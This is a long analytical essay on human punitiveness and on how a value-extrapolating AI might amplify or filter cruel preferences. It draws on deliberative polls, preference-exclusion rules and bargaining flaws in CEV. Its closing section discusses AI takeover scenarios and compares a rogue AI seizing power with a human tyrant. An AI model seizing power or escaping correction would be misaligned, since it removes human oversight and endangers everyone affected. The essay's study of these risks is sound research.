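The best test of how discussion affects punitiveness took place in April 1994, when researchers brought 301 people to Manchester to talk about crime. This was the world's first deliberative poll, an attempt to find out what the public would think about an issue if it knew more and thought harder. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report in *Considered Opinions* that interviewers questioned 869 randomly selected British voters and invited them all to Manchester. Those who came closely resembled those who stayed at home, although they knew somewhat more about law and politics.

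The participants received a balanced briefing booklet in advance. Over the weekend they spent about ten and a half hours either in small groups with trained moderators or questioning experts and politicians. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire as before.

Answers to 12 of the 16 questions about punishment changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards less punitive views. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest support.

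| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Make life sentences mean life | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

The first three changes are statistically significant, and the last three are not. Large majorities still wanted to bring back the death penalty and make prisons more unpleasant. The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* reports that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Luskin and colleagues had the impression that many participants had learned how expensive prison is and that it may even be counterproductive.

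This is roughly the pattern we would expect if discussion changed people's minds about what punishment accomplishes but not about what criminals deserve. The cost of prison is a reason to send fewer burglars there, but not a reason to think that a murderer deserves a comfortable cell. The fit isn't perfect, since support for automatic life sentences fell too. The questionnaire also had no question about why people wanted tougher prisons, and some may have hoped that unpleasant ones would deter crime.

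The average answer on the death penalty stayed stable because changes in each direction cancelled out. Only 58% of participants gave exactly the same answer both times, and 8% switched sides completely. After people deliberated together, their views on punishment as a whole were milder on average but more varied. On an index from 0 to 1 that combined most of the questions, the average fell from 0.597 to 0.537, while the standard deviation rose from 0.157 to 0.180.

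Participants learned a lot. For instance, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. People who knew the most facts at the end had also changed their views on punishment more. Someone who answered all seven factual questions correctly moved further along the index than someone who answered none, by about 7.5% of its length. This is some evidence that learning, and not just the wish to fit in, changed people's minds. But the poll had no control group, and it's impossible to tell how much of the change came from the booklet, the experts or the other participants.

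### Five hundred juries

By contrast, discussion raised dollar punishments in an American experiment with over 500 mock juries and more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, compared jurors' individual judgments of a case before discussion with their jury's decision afterward. When juries set punishments in dollars, their awards were systematically higher than the median juror had wanted. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

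*Deliberating about Dollars* also reports that when jurors instead rated how severe the punishment should be, discussion usually made juries that started out lenient more lenient and juries that started out harsh harsher. Discussion made the dollar awards more erratic.

In Manchester, by contrast, small groups did not consistently become more extreme. The average view moved further from the midpoint of the punishment index in only two of the 20 groups. A participant's group had some influence on how far their views shifted, but being in the harshest group rather than the mildest would have changed their position by only about 7% of the scale.

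Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The people in Manchester had experts to question, a booklet that presented both sides, and moderators who made sure opposing arguments were heard. They also discussed crime policy in general and answered private questionnaires, so they never had to agree. The jurors were punishing a particular wrongdoer and had to agree on a single verdict. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

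This contrast is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Yudkowsky does, that extrapolation will make people kinder by letting them influence one another. Simulated people might become somewhat milder if they talked things over like the Manchester participants, but if they deliberated like the jurors, groups that already wanted severe punishment would want even harsher punishment. A simulated society with no moderators might well behave more like a jury.

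### Hearing the whole story

People often become less punitive when they learn the details of a particular crime. *Information and punitiveness* describes experiments from the 1980s in which the Canadian researchers Anthony Doob and Julian Roberts randomly gave people either newspaper reports of real sentences or detailed information from the court hearings. The people given newspaper reports were significantly more punitive and more likely to disapprove of the judge's decision. Researchers have since found similar results in the Netherlands and Australia.

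An Irish experiment found an exception. In 2007 the broadcaster RTÉ invited about 100 members of the public to a studio, gave them a short summary of a violent rape and asked them to choose a sentence. Actors then performed key parts of the trial from the transcripts. The audience heard the victim describe how the attack had affected her. They also heard that the rapist had no previous convictions, had suffered sexual abuse and bullying as a child, was being treated for depression and said he felt great remorse. They then chose a sentence again.

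The median sentence was ten years both times. The share who wanted life imprisonment fell by five percentage points, but a change that small could easily be due to chance. When the audience learned that the real judge had imposed six years, with the last 18 months suspended, 56% called that sentence much too lenient. The share who thought judges do a poor or very poor job rose from 28% to 54%.

This is limited evidence. The audience was more worried about crime than the general public, and another rape sentence had caused an uproar just before filming. The actor who played the defendant was rather unlikeable, and there was little time for discussion. But the result suggests that when people hear everything about a terrible crime, the victim's suffering may influence them as much as the offender's childhood. An idealized observer would know about both in far more detail than any studio audience.

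### Wanting to be a different person

Making people more like the person they wish they were could reduce cruelty only in those who wish they were less cruel, and it's not obvious how many malevolent people wish this.

Most people say they would like to change their personalities at least a little, and they commonly want to become more agreeable, which includes being kinder and more considerate. But wanting to change isn't enough. In a 2019 study by the psychologist Nathan Hudson and colleagues, students accepted weekly challenges meant to move them towards the traits they wanted. Those who completed more challenges changed more, while accepting challenges without completing them didn't help.

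Hudson later reported that exercises meant to make students more agreeable also lowered their scores for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can weaken some of their dark traits in a few months without surgery or drugs. But the participants were ordinary students who described their own personalities, and some may have reported the improvement they hoped for. The three traits also do not include sadism. And even if practising small kindnesses makes a student slightly less manipulative, it might do little to change a tyrant who has had people tortured.

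There is much less evidence about what highly malevolent people want. Althaus and Baumann point out that those with good self-control rarely seek help, which suggests that many of them don't see their personalities as a problem. But they might also avoid clinics because they distrust doctors or fear what a diagnosis would do to their careers. Some might like to be less cruel, but not if it meant giving up an advantage over other people. Researchers could ask them, though the answers might not be honest. It might be better to ask about a hypothetical pill than a course of exercises, because someone who refused an effortless and harmless cure for his cruelty would be showing that he wanted to keep it.

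### How long a change of mind lasts

Information about what punishment achieves has the best record of reducing punitiveness among these factors. A short wait also reduces retaliation, at least when retaliating requires giving up a lot. Doubts about free will have little effect, and discussion can make people more or less punitive depending on who takes part and how they talk.

The reductions often fade. The students in the death penalty classes returned to their original views within two or three years. In a randomized experiment on attitudes to punishment, information and deliberation produced significant changes that had vanished nine months later. But participants in the Manchester poll still held milder views many months afterwards, according to *Information and punitiveness*. Hough and Park (2002), in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, take the poll as a sign that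 public attitudes can change with more education. Deliberation can have other lasting effects. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* compares a control group with more than 500 American voters who spent a weekend discussing national issues, and finds that the two groups voted differently a year later. It attributes this to the weekend making people more engaged in politics, but politically engaged people could hold any view of punishment.

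Fading matters less for extrapolation than it might seem, because it has two possible explanations. Suppose a student turns against the death penalty in class after learning how often courts convict innocent people, but supports it again three years later. If he has forgotten what he learned, his opinion at the end of the class is the better guide to what he would want with full knowledge. If he remembers it all and has decided that murderers should die anyway, his later opinion is the better guide. Follow-up surveys that measure only support cannot distinguish these cases, but researchers could do so by testing what the students still know, or by teaching them the same facts again and seeing whether their support falls a second time.

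Even a permanent change after a weekend of deliberation would be weak evidence of where long reflection leads. Luskin and colleagues claim only that their participants became more like ideal citizens. They think the direction of the change is more informative than the opinions people ended up with, and they admit that even the direction could reverse if people learned and thought more. For example, someone might stop supporting long prison sentences after learning that they don't deter crime, then spend years reading victims' accounts and conclude that the sentences were right for a different reason.

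Most of the experiments also taught people about the practical effects of punishment rather than about what offenders deserve. A deliberative poll could address retribution directly by asking whether the criminal on the tropical island should suffer. Participants would answer, spend a weekend hearing from philosophers, victims and former prisoners, and then answer again. If most of them still wanted him to suffer, facts about deterrence or the cost of prison could not explain why.

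## Excluding cruel preferences before they count

Some people might still want to hurt others after reflecting, and some would never reflect. A system that combines many people's preferences could instead exclude any that are cruel. Such a rule, called preference exclusion, gives certain preferences no weight, however strong or popular they are.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed such a rule in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He was a utilitarian who thought society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and count everyone's equally. But if a large crowd wants to see one person suffer, the crowd's preferences could outweigh the victim's. Harsanyi therefore wanted to remove "sadism, envy, resentment or malice" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*) from the preferences that society counts, while still counting a malicious person's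 other preferences. He argued that utilitarians act out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige them to help him hurt another out of malice.

The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering" preferences in a 1986 essay. He distinguished filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out, such as constitutional rights. Such a right could protect a hated man from torture, but his enemies' wishes could still put him last in the queue for surgery. If the system ignored those wishes from the start, they could not affect his place in the queue.

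The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the idea to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* explains that he favours value extraction over hand-written reward functions. Machines that learned their goals from people would also pick up people's ill will towards each other. Russell agrees with Harsanyi and suggests that designers make machines ignore this ill will.

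### How small hatreds add up

Suppose that a person's utility, meaning how well things go by that person's own preferences, depends on their own welfare and on other people's:

U(i) = w(i) + the sum, over every other person j, of a(i,j) × w(j)

Here w(i) is person i's own welfare, and the coefficient a(i,j) is how much i cares about j's welfare. A loving mother might have a coefficient of 0.9 towards her son. A coefficient of 0 means indifference, and a negative one means i wants j to be worse off.

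Imagine a world of three people, in which Alice and Bob each have a coefficient of −0.6 towards Carl and nobody otherwise cares about anyone else. If a system adds up the three utilities, Carl's welfare appears once in his own utility and once in each of theirs:

Total = w(Alice) + w(Bob) + (1 − 0.6 − 0.6) × w(Carl) = w(Alice) + w(Bob) − 0.2 × w(Carl)

A system that maximized this total would make Carl suffer. If his welfare fell from 10 to −10, he would lose 20 units of utility, but Alice and Bob would gain 12 each, so the total would rise by 4. If the system set negative coefficients to zero, the weight on Carl's welfare would go back to 1 and the same change would lower the total by 20.

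This could happen even if nobody hated Carl very much. If a thousand people each had a coefficient of −0.002 towards him, the weight on his welfare would be 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse for him than the first case. Each of these people would give up one unit of their own welfare only if Carl lost more than 500. For a murderer known to a hundred million people, an average coefficient of −0.00000001 would cancel the weight on his welfare. Mild but widespread vengefulness could therefore do more damage than a few sadists.

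Affection adds up in the same way. A singer with a million fans who each had a coefficient of 0.001 would have a weight of 1,001, while a man without friends would have a weight of 1. Russell's rule would not change this. In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that society should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious, which would give the singer and the friendless man equal weight.

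But neither rule necessarily removes a sadist's pleasure. Ng's argument is about what he calls non-affective altruism and malice, meaning concern for others that goes beyond its effect on one's own feelings. If Alice enjoys Carl's pain, her enjoyment is part of her own welfare, so the system would still count it after setting her coefficient to zero. If ten people each gained 3 units of pleasure from watching Carl lose 20, the total would rise by 10. To prevent this, the system would have to trace each pleasure to its source and discount those that came from cruelty.

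### Envy, justice and protection

Envy is also on Harsanyi's list, but it is harder to separate from other motives. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with a coefficient of 0.3, but also loses half a unit of utility for every unit by which his welfare exceeds hers:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + 0.3 × w(Bob) − 0.5 × (w(Bob) − w(Alice)) = 1.5 × w(Alice) − 0.2 × w(Bob)

A filter applied only to the final coefficient would change −0.2 to zero and discard Alice's affection for Bob. It would also leave her own welfare with a weight of 1.5, so she would count for more than someone who envied nobody. A better filter would remove the envy before adding the terms together, but this would require distinguishing her envy from her affection. Russell discusses a similar formula and is more hesitant to exclude envy and pride than sadism, because so much of people's self-esteem comes from comparing themselves with others.

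Retribution is even harder to exclude, because people who want it usually see it as a moral view. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a powerful AI should have, makes this point in a comment on *managing risks while trying to do good*. He writes that the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture has recurred throughout history, and he thinks a person who sincerely tries to do good can be very dangerous to others. A system that learned values from someone who held this idea might record a positive weight on justice rather than a negative weight on heretics' welfare. A filter that searched for negative weights would miss this preference, even though heretics would suffer just as much from it.

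If designers ignored every moral view that would make someone worse off, they would exclude good causes such as abolitionism, which made slave owners worse off. To separate abolitionists from people who want heretics burned, designers would need a way to tell whether someone wants the harm itself or something else that requires it.

Researchers disagree about which preferences count as cruel. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes spite, envy and malice as antisocial but treats paying to punish people who break social norms as prosocial. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts vengefulness as a form of spite. Marta's preference for paying 10 euros to make a cheat lose 30 would probably pass a filter based on the first view but not one based on the second.

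A single coefficient also misrepresents anyone who believes in proportionate punishment, because a coefficient of −0.6 has the same effect after a thousand years of punishment as on the first day. A system that used this formula without a filter would treat a moderate retributivist like a sadist.

Filters also have to distinguish a wish to punish from a wish for protection. Suppose a woman wants her violent former husband in prison. Her wish should count if she wants to be safe, because it then concerns her own welfare, but Harsanyi's rule might exclude it if she wants him to suffer. She may well want both, and her request would be the same either way. A system would leave her in danger if it mistook her fear for malice, and would carry out her revenge if it made the opposite mistake.

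The thought experiment about the criminal on the tropical island suggests that the system could ask whether she would be content if he lived comfortably somewhere he could never reach her. If she would, the system could protect her without hurting him. But if people knew that fear counted and hatred did not, they would have a reason to describe their hatred as fear. Some would believe it themselves, like Fred, who hated Steve and told himself he was protecting others.

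### Overruling the person who holds the wish

Correcting a mistake can help someone get what they want, but that defence doesn't apply to excluding a wish they have thought about carefully. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi (1992) bases utility on informed preferences, the ones a person would have after making full use of all the relevant information. He also discards preferences he considers spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

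Otherwise, Harsanyi defers to the person concerned. He thinks only a drug addict's own careful judgement can determine whether the addict would be better off without the drug. A considered wish for revenge could meet the same standard, since the avenger might know all the facts and be neither compulsive nor self-deceived. His wish therefore has to be excluded because of what fulfilling it would do to someone else.

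Many vengeful people might accept this as a fair exchange. Each would lose the power to have the system hurt their enemies but would gain protection from everyone who hated them. Goodin's essay suggests they might also agree because people have preferences about which of their own preferences should count. A man might want his neighbour's business to fail and still think that a government should ignore this. But someone who saw punishment as a duty might refuse the exchange, even if it protected them.

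Yudkowsky considered a version of CEV in which designers would extrapolate compassion but not hatred. He objected that preferring compassion is itself a human judgement, and that extrapolation should work out such judgements for everyone. He also opposed writing rights into the initial design, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. He thought that designers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world.

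His objection is stronger against a long list of rights than against one narrow exclusion. If designers wrongly exclude a just demand for punishment, some wrongdoers will suffer less than they deserve, but that is less bad than the torture that could result from wrongly including a popular hatred. Yudkowsky himself wanted it to be easier to block an outcome than to bring one about. Designers could let the extrapolated population repeal the exclusion later, but then a vengeful majority might repeal it.

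### Bargaining with someone who wants to hurt you

Under CEV, an AI usually leaves matters alone when people disagree, but sometimes it has to choose. Arbital compares this to bringing one kind of juice to two people. The best choice is a juice that both like. If there is none, the next best is one that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, perhaps with a coin flip to decide who gets their way.

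For larger conflicts, Arbital refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. In the version for CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain before they vote. A delegate can concede questions its person hardly cares about in return for support on one that matters a great deal to that person. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could therefore prevent it if most other people gained little from it.

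The delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote, so that an option with 20% of the votes would have a 20% chance of winning, though no lottery takes place. This pretence is meant to protect minorities, because if delegates expected the largest bloc to win, 51% of people could do whatever they liked to the other 49%.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) argues that this pretence would give enormous power to people who want to hurt others. In an example suggested by a reader, four people want everyone to have cake, while a fifth is a sadist who wants to beat the others. The invented numbers below show how much each side values the possible results.

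| Result | Each of the four | The sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Cake for everyone | 1 | 0 |
| A light spanking for the four | −1 | 5 |
| A severe beating for the four | −20 | 10 |
| No deal: 80% chance of cake, 20% chance of the beating | −3.2 | 2 |

Without a deal, each of the four delegates expects a value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2 for the person they represent. The light spanking is better than that, and the sadist also prefers it to a 20% chance of the beating, so all five delegates vote for it, although four of the five people wanted cake. In an ordinary majority vote, the four would have got cake, but they could also have voted to beat the sadist.

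The sadist's threat is real because he wants the beating, and his delegate would vote for it. It gives him leverage because he can harm the others far more than they could gain from cake. Someone who only wanted all the cake for himself would have much less leverage, since the worst he could do is leave the others with nothing. They would expect 0.8 without a deal, so they would concede very little to him.

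Skilful delegates might persuade the sadist to accept a gentler spanking, since he gains from any deal worth more than 2 to him. In Cederborg's own, far more extreme example, a tiny group of fanatics wants everyone else tormented as much as possible, and the other delegates agree to a lesser punishment. For each heretic, the AI creates a million billion minds that the heretic cares about and torments them for a million billion years. Cederborg argues that delegates would accept even this if the AI could imagine something far worse. His argument shows that the model sets no acceptable limit on what the fanatics could demand, although they might not get such a severe punishment because a milder one might also satisfy them.

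Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note he added to the Arbital entry in 2023. He imagines that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, an ordinary person expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, which is slightly worse than an empty future. The 1% could therefore demand the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start bargaining from such a lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. According to Cederborg, nobody had noticed it for more than a decade.

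The flaw comes from one way of combining wishes, and designers could choose another. The reader who suggested the cake example also doubted that a real superintelligence's values would be as tidy as those in this model. But Cederborg thinks that any AI built to do what a group wants is dangerous to the group's members, because in a population of billions, each person would have almost no influence over which wishes about them the AI adopted.

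### A say over wishes about yourself

Cederborg's remedy is to give Steve that influence. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless it amounted to concern for his well-being or Steve approved of the AI considering it. The same rule would apply to everyone. In the cake example, the sadist's delegate could no longer threaten a beating, and the others would have no reason to offer him a spanking.

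This is similar to Russell's rule, with consent added. If Steve enjoys boxing, he can approve of an opponent's wish to hit him. Consent also avoids some of the difficulty with moral views, because a wish to see Steve burn for the sake of justice is still a wish about Steve, which he could reject whatever its motive.

But Steve could also reject a wish to lock him up. If he is a murderer, his neighbours' demand for his imprisonment isn't based on concern for his well-being, and he is unlikely to approve of it. The AI could treat the demand as a wish for the neighbours' own safety, but then it would have to distinguish protection from punishment after all.

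The exception for concern could allow some cruel preferences to count. An inquisitor who tortures a heretic to save him from hell and a father who beats his son to make him a better man are both concerned for their victims' well-being. Extrapolation might correct their beliefs about hell and beatings. If it didn't, the AI would need its own account of well-being, which its designers might have to write.

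Cederborg presents his rule as the start of a large family of designs, and says that giving people such influence is necessary but not sufficient for safety. Yudkowsky had already given a reason to be wary of designs that start with individuals, which is that they could never change the rules for how individuals affect each other, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He thought a system based on humanity's collective wishes could still hand control to individuals later. Cederborg would reply that a collective system's mistakes might kill people or leave them unable to correct those mistakes.

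### Victims without a vote

Suppose a sadist wants to create new minds and torture them. Under Cederborg's rule, nobody in the population has a say over this wish because it is not about anyone who already exists. The formula has the same gap if its total leaves out the utility of newly created minds. Carl's welfare starts with a weight of 1 because his own utility is part of the total, but a new mind's welfare would count only as much as other people cared about it. Setting negative coefficients to zero would stop the system from treating the mind's suffering as a benefit, but if nobody cared about the mind, the system would still let it suffer for someone's slight convenience.

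This was part of Yudkowsky's worry about a world in which only 20% of people cared about niceness. Even if the other 80% were callous rather than sadistic, they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it.

Arbital describes a possible safeguard in which the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the project's contributors would approve the result as a whole, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would reject it, the AI would extrapolate humanity's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The AI would then repeat the check and shut down if the contributors would reject the second result too. Arbital defends the exclusion by arguing that a person can hardly demand consideration for a part of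 himself that would give none to anyone else.

This filter would catch callousness, which Harsanyi's does not. But it could miss a retributivist who cared about other people, consulted them and still thought murderers should suffer. It would also give the contributors a veto that nobody else had, so the outcome would depend heavily on who they were.

None of these filters would restrain an upload acting alone. If Alice were the only person who hated Carl, a system that combined everyone's utilities would give his welfare a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it would protect him even without a filter. An upload of Alice would act on her utility alone, in which Carl's welfare has a weight of −0.6. Other AI systems could refuse to help the upload hurt him, but that would protect him only while the upload needed their help.

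## How much suffering these dispositions could cause, and how hand-written values compare

An upload of Alice could make Carl's life unbearable and still be kind to everyone else. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that most hatred is similarly limited to particular people. He accepts that a ruler with complete power might torture his enemies forever. But even a ruler with thousands of enemies could keep them all in agony on the old Earth while happy people settle the rest of the universe. Habryka thinks the bad would outweigh the good only if the ruler created new victims, such as trillions of copies of one enemy, and that very few people would want to do that to someone they hate.

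### A trillion copies of Bob

One reader could easily imagine someone so obsessed with Bob that he would keep making copies of him to torture. He puts Bob through the worst torture possible and is furious that Bob isn't suffering more. Once Bob's pain can't be increased, making another Bob is the only thing left that feels like hurting him more. Each copy brings brief relief but doesn't lessen the hatred, so he keeps making them. Habryka replied that impulses like this are unlikely to lead to action on such a scale, because he is not imagining an AI that grants every wish like an evil genie. His reply assumes that the hatred would not survive reflection, which the same reader disputed.

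The reader also imagined someone who has nothing against Bob but locks characters from the computer game The Sims in a basement because he finds it funny. This person might torture a trillion Bobs precisely because nobody could have a reason to do it.

People who enjoy cruelty for its variety would have no reason to stop at one victim. One commenter compared them to art lovers, who don't think the paintings already on Earth are enough, and saw no reason why a considered taste for torture should scale differently from other human tastes. Habryka's main answer was that such people are rare.

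Thane Ruthenis pointed out that hatred with a specific target can still have a great many victims. Someone who hates a whole group may feel that the world is right only if that group exists and suffers. He also questioned whether there would be enough happiness to outweigh the suffering. A thoroughly selfish dictator might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep only a small court to terrorize. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children, and wants their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe.

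Habryka also argues that if a ruler wanted people only for some purpose, such as admiring him or losing battles to him, an AI that designed them perfectly for that purpose would probably leave out most of what makes suffering possible. He compares them to the ideal cow for making meat, which would be a mass of muscle and fat cells that feels nothing. One commenter objected that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad wishes, though it may equally imply that a ruler who wants contented subjects, rather than submissive ones, doesn't need them to have real minds.

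The argument also works better for spite than for sadism. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler explains that a spiteful person wants to frustrate what someone else wants, while a sadist wants the victim to suffer. A machine victim with goals but no feelings could satisfy a spiteful person, but not a sadist who knew that it felt nothing. Efficient design might therefore remove the suffering from conquest, but it could not remove suffering that is itself the goal.

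### How much torture a good future can outweigh

Some people would reject Habryka's conclusion even if he were right about the number of victims. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows.

Habryka called a similar view confused. He asked the commenter who held it to imagine a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The same ratio across people instead of time is one tortured person for about three trillion happy ones. The commenter replied that the comparison assumes endless torture is the same as many separate tenths of a second of it, and that we can add up good and bad across times and people. The first assumption looks doubtful. Someone who has been in agony for a year and expects it never to end is in a very different state from someone who feels a flash of pain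 and forgets it. But the commenter admitted that rejecting these assumptions also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept.

For anyone willing to add up happiness and suffering across people, whether a future containing torture is better than extinction depends on how many years of good life one year of torture cancels. The table calls this number w and counts extinction as zero. It assumes a million billion people at any time, all of them happy except the victims. Such a future is better than extinction if w is below the figure in the right-hand column.

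| Victims | Break-even value of w |
|---|---|
| Bob alone | About a million billion |
| 10,000 enemies | About 100 billion |
| A trillion copies of Bob | About 1,000 |
| One person in every hundred | 99 |

The first two rows support Habryka, since few people who accept this kind of addition would put w in the billions. But his 3% chance that Putin actively wants people to suffer matters more. Suppose, pessimistically, that such a man would fill the whole future with victims, and that the future would otherwise be good. The future's expected value is then 0.97 − 0.03w, which is negative if w is above about 32. On these assumptions, anyone who would refuse a day of torture in return for 32 good days should prefer extinction. If only one in a hundred such men would do this, the threshold rises to about 3,300 good days, or nine years.

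Many people would refuse the first exchange, and rather fewer the second. So even a small chance that a ruler wants suffering without limit matters much more than whether he tortures thousands of personal enemies.

People also disagree about whether an empty future is a loss. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the view that extinction is bad only because of how it happens from the view that it is also bad because it prevents the good that would have followed. Someone who holds the first view would not regret that happy people never existed, and so might think that creating them does little to make up for torture. The commenter who rejected the paradise similarly gave more weight to the wishes of people already alive. This commenter would accept some risk of torture on their behalf if they would agree to it without knowing who would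 suffer, especially if individuals could opt out by refusing to be uploaded.

### Sentences longer than a life

The wish for retribution is much more common than sadism, and digital minds would remove several of its current limits. The philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how technology might lengthen sentences in *Enhanced punishment* (2013), a blog post she wrote when a court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka for his murder. They had starved and beaten him. According to *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on the same blog, they received the longest sentence possible in Britain, with a minimum of thirty years. Roache later added a note saying that she did not advocate the methods she had described.

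The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* describes two ways to lengthen the punishment a prisoner experiences. A drug could alter a prisoner's sense of time, so that one night felt like a long sentence. With mind transfer, a criminal could serve "a millennium of hard labour" between sunrise and sunset. To fit a thousand years into twelve hours, an upload would have to run about 730,000 times faster than a living brain. At a thousand times normal speed, the same sentence would take a year.

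Such a sentence would also be cheap. According to the article, a British prison place costs more than £30,000 a year, so a thousand years in an ordinary prison would cost over £30 million. In the Manchester poll, people seem to have become less keen on prison partly because they learned what it cost. They would lose that reason for restraint if a thousand-year sentence cost no more than a day of computing.

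Copying could multiply a punishment without anyone wanting more victims. Suppose a murderer is uploaded and his employers make a thousand copies of him, who all remember the murder. A judge would have to decide whether every copy was guilty or only one, and if so which. If the judge found them all guilty and gave each thirty years, the sentences would total 30,000 years for one crime. If a prisoner broke down or died, the authorities could restore him from a backup and continue the sentence.

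A careful retributivist would object to much of this. If a murder deserves thirty years as the prisoner experiences them, running him faster should only make his sentence end sooner. But the people who supported consecutive life sentences, which no prisoner could live long enough to serve, might not object.

People also want to punish machines. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review the little research on this in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people who discovered that a computer program had given them an unfair share of some money would give up part of their own reward so that the computer got less, though they later recognized that money meant nothing to it. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm. They thought punishment was unlikely to work as retribution or deterrence but might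 reform the system, much as feedback does.

Ungless and colleagues worry that this will leave victims unsatisfied. Punishing the developers might not help, because victims can't choose to be satisfied by the suffering of someone other than the apparent culprit. Deleting the AI might not help either if people don't see deletion as a harm. The review also warns that to deter an AI, designers would have to make it averse to punishment, which could mean making it able to suffer.

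Nobody in these studies asked for an AI to be tortured, and cutting a computer's reward in a game is a very mild punishment. But people may be poor judges of when a machine is suffering. In another experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe, participants hesitated to switch off a robot only if it objected and said it was afraid of the dark. An AI that suffered without saying so might therefore get no sympathy.

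### Goals with no interest in minds

Everything so far in this section depends on someone wanting others to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that people or AI systems cause on purpose from suffering that is a by-product of some other large-scale goal. An AI that wanted only paperclips could cause suffering only as a by-product, unless it used torture as a threat.

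In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives reasons to expect fairly little of it. Once an AI's paperclip factory is running, the most efficient design may be a fixed process with simple parts. There would be few accidents and no hunger, predators or quarrels. A few intelligent robots would supervise, and the AI would also use some computing power for research and planning.

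Building factories on unfamiliar planets would be harder, and the robots doing it would need to avoid danger and notice when things went wrong. Tomasik thinks they might feel something like fear or stress, as animals do. They might also be distressed at failing the AI they served. If the AI simulated other planets to find out what aliens it might meet, the simulated creatures could suffer too. But detailed simulations would take so much computing power that the AI would probably use rough ones.

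A future shaped by human goals would probably contain many more minds than one shaped by a goal of making paperclips, because people get bored and want variety. Tomasik hopes most of those minds would not suffer terribly, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Even human goals that contain no cruelty could therefore lead to more suffering, along with far more happiness.

Tomasik worries most about an AI with nearly human values that nobody can switch off. An AI with random goals, such as making paperclips, has almost no chance of creating suffering humans, because its goals have so little to do with people. If an AI has human values and remains under control, people can correct its mistakes. But an AI that narrowly missed human values might create humanlike minds that went mad in an alien environment, and nobody could stop it. Tomasik says that this analysis has "huge error bars", but if he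 is right, a method of value extraction that mostly works could cause more suffering than one that fails completely.

An indifferent AI would also do nothing to stop suffering that others caused. Sotala and Gloor (2017) point out that a superintelligence could prevent some risks of extreme suffering as well as create others. Comparing systems only by the harm they would do therefore undervalues kind ones.

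### A human tyrant or a rogue AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person who uses AI to seize control of the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish and cruel, and ordinary life sometimes still does, but developers choose what to reward an AI for and can watch it constantly. Davidson therefore expects an average AI to live up to human moral standards better than an average person. He was writing about the models of early 2025 and describes his essay as a rough research note.

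However, average people and average AI systems don't take over the world. Suppose people's values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only those who score below −2 try to seize power. The people who try would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI values are better on average.

Davidson uses this kind of reasoning but qualifies it. He thinks whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects rules and accepts correction, and less on its ultimate goals. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that its developers had failed to make it obedient, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

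A single score also doesn't distinguish worthless values from hostile ones. A universe of torture would be much worse than a universe of paperclips, which is worth roughly nothing once everyone is dead. Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI systems to act from sadism or revenge, and that those who seize power are especially likely to have dark traits. Like Habryka, he accepts that a dictator who had won completely would have less need to be ruthless, but he still leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

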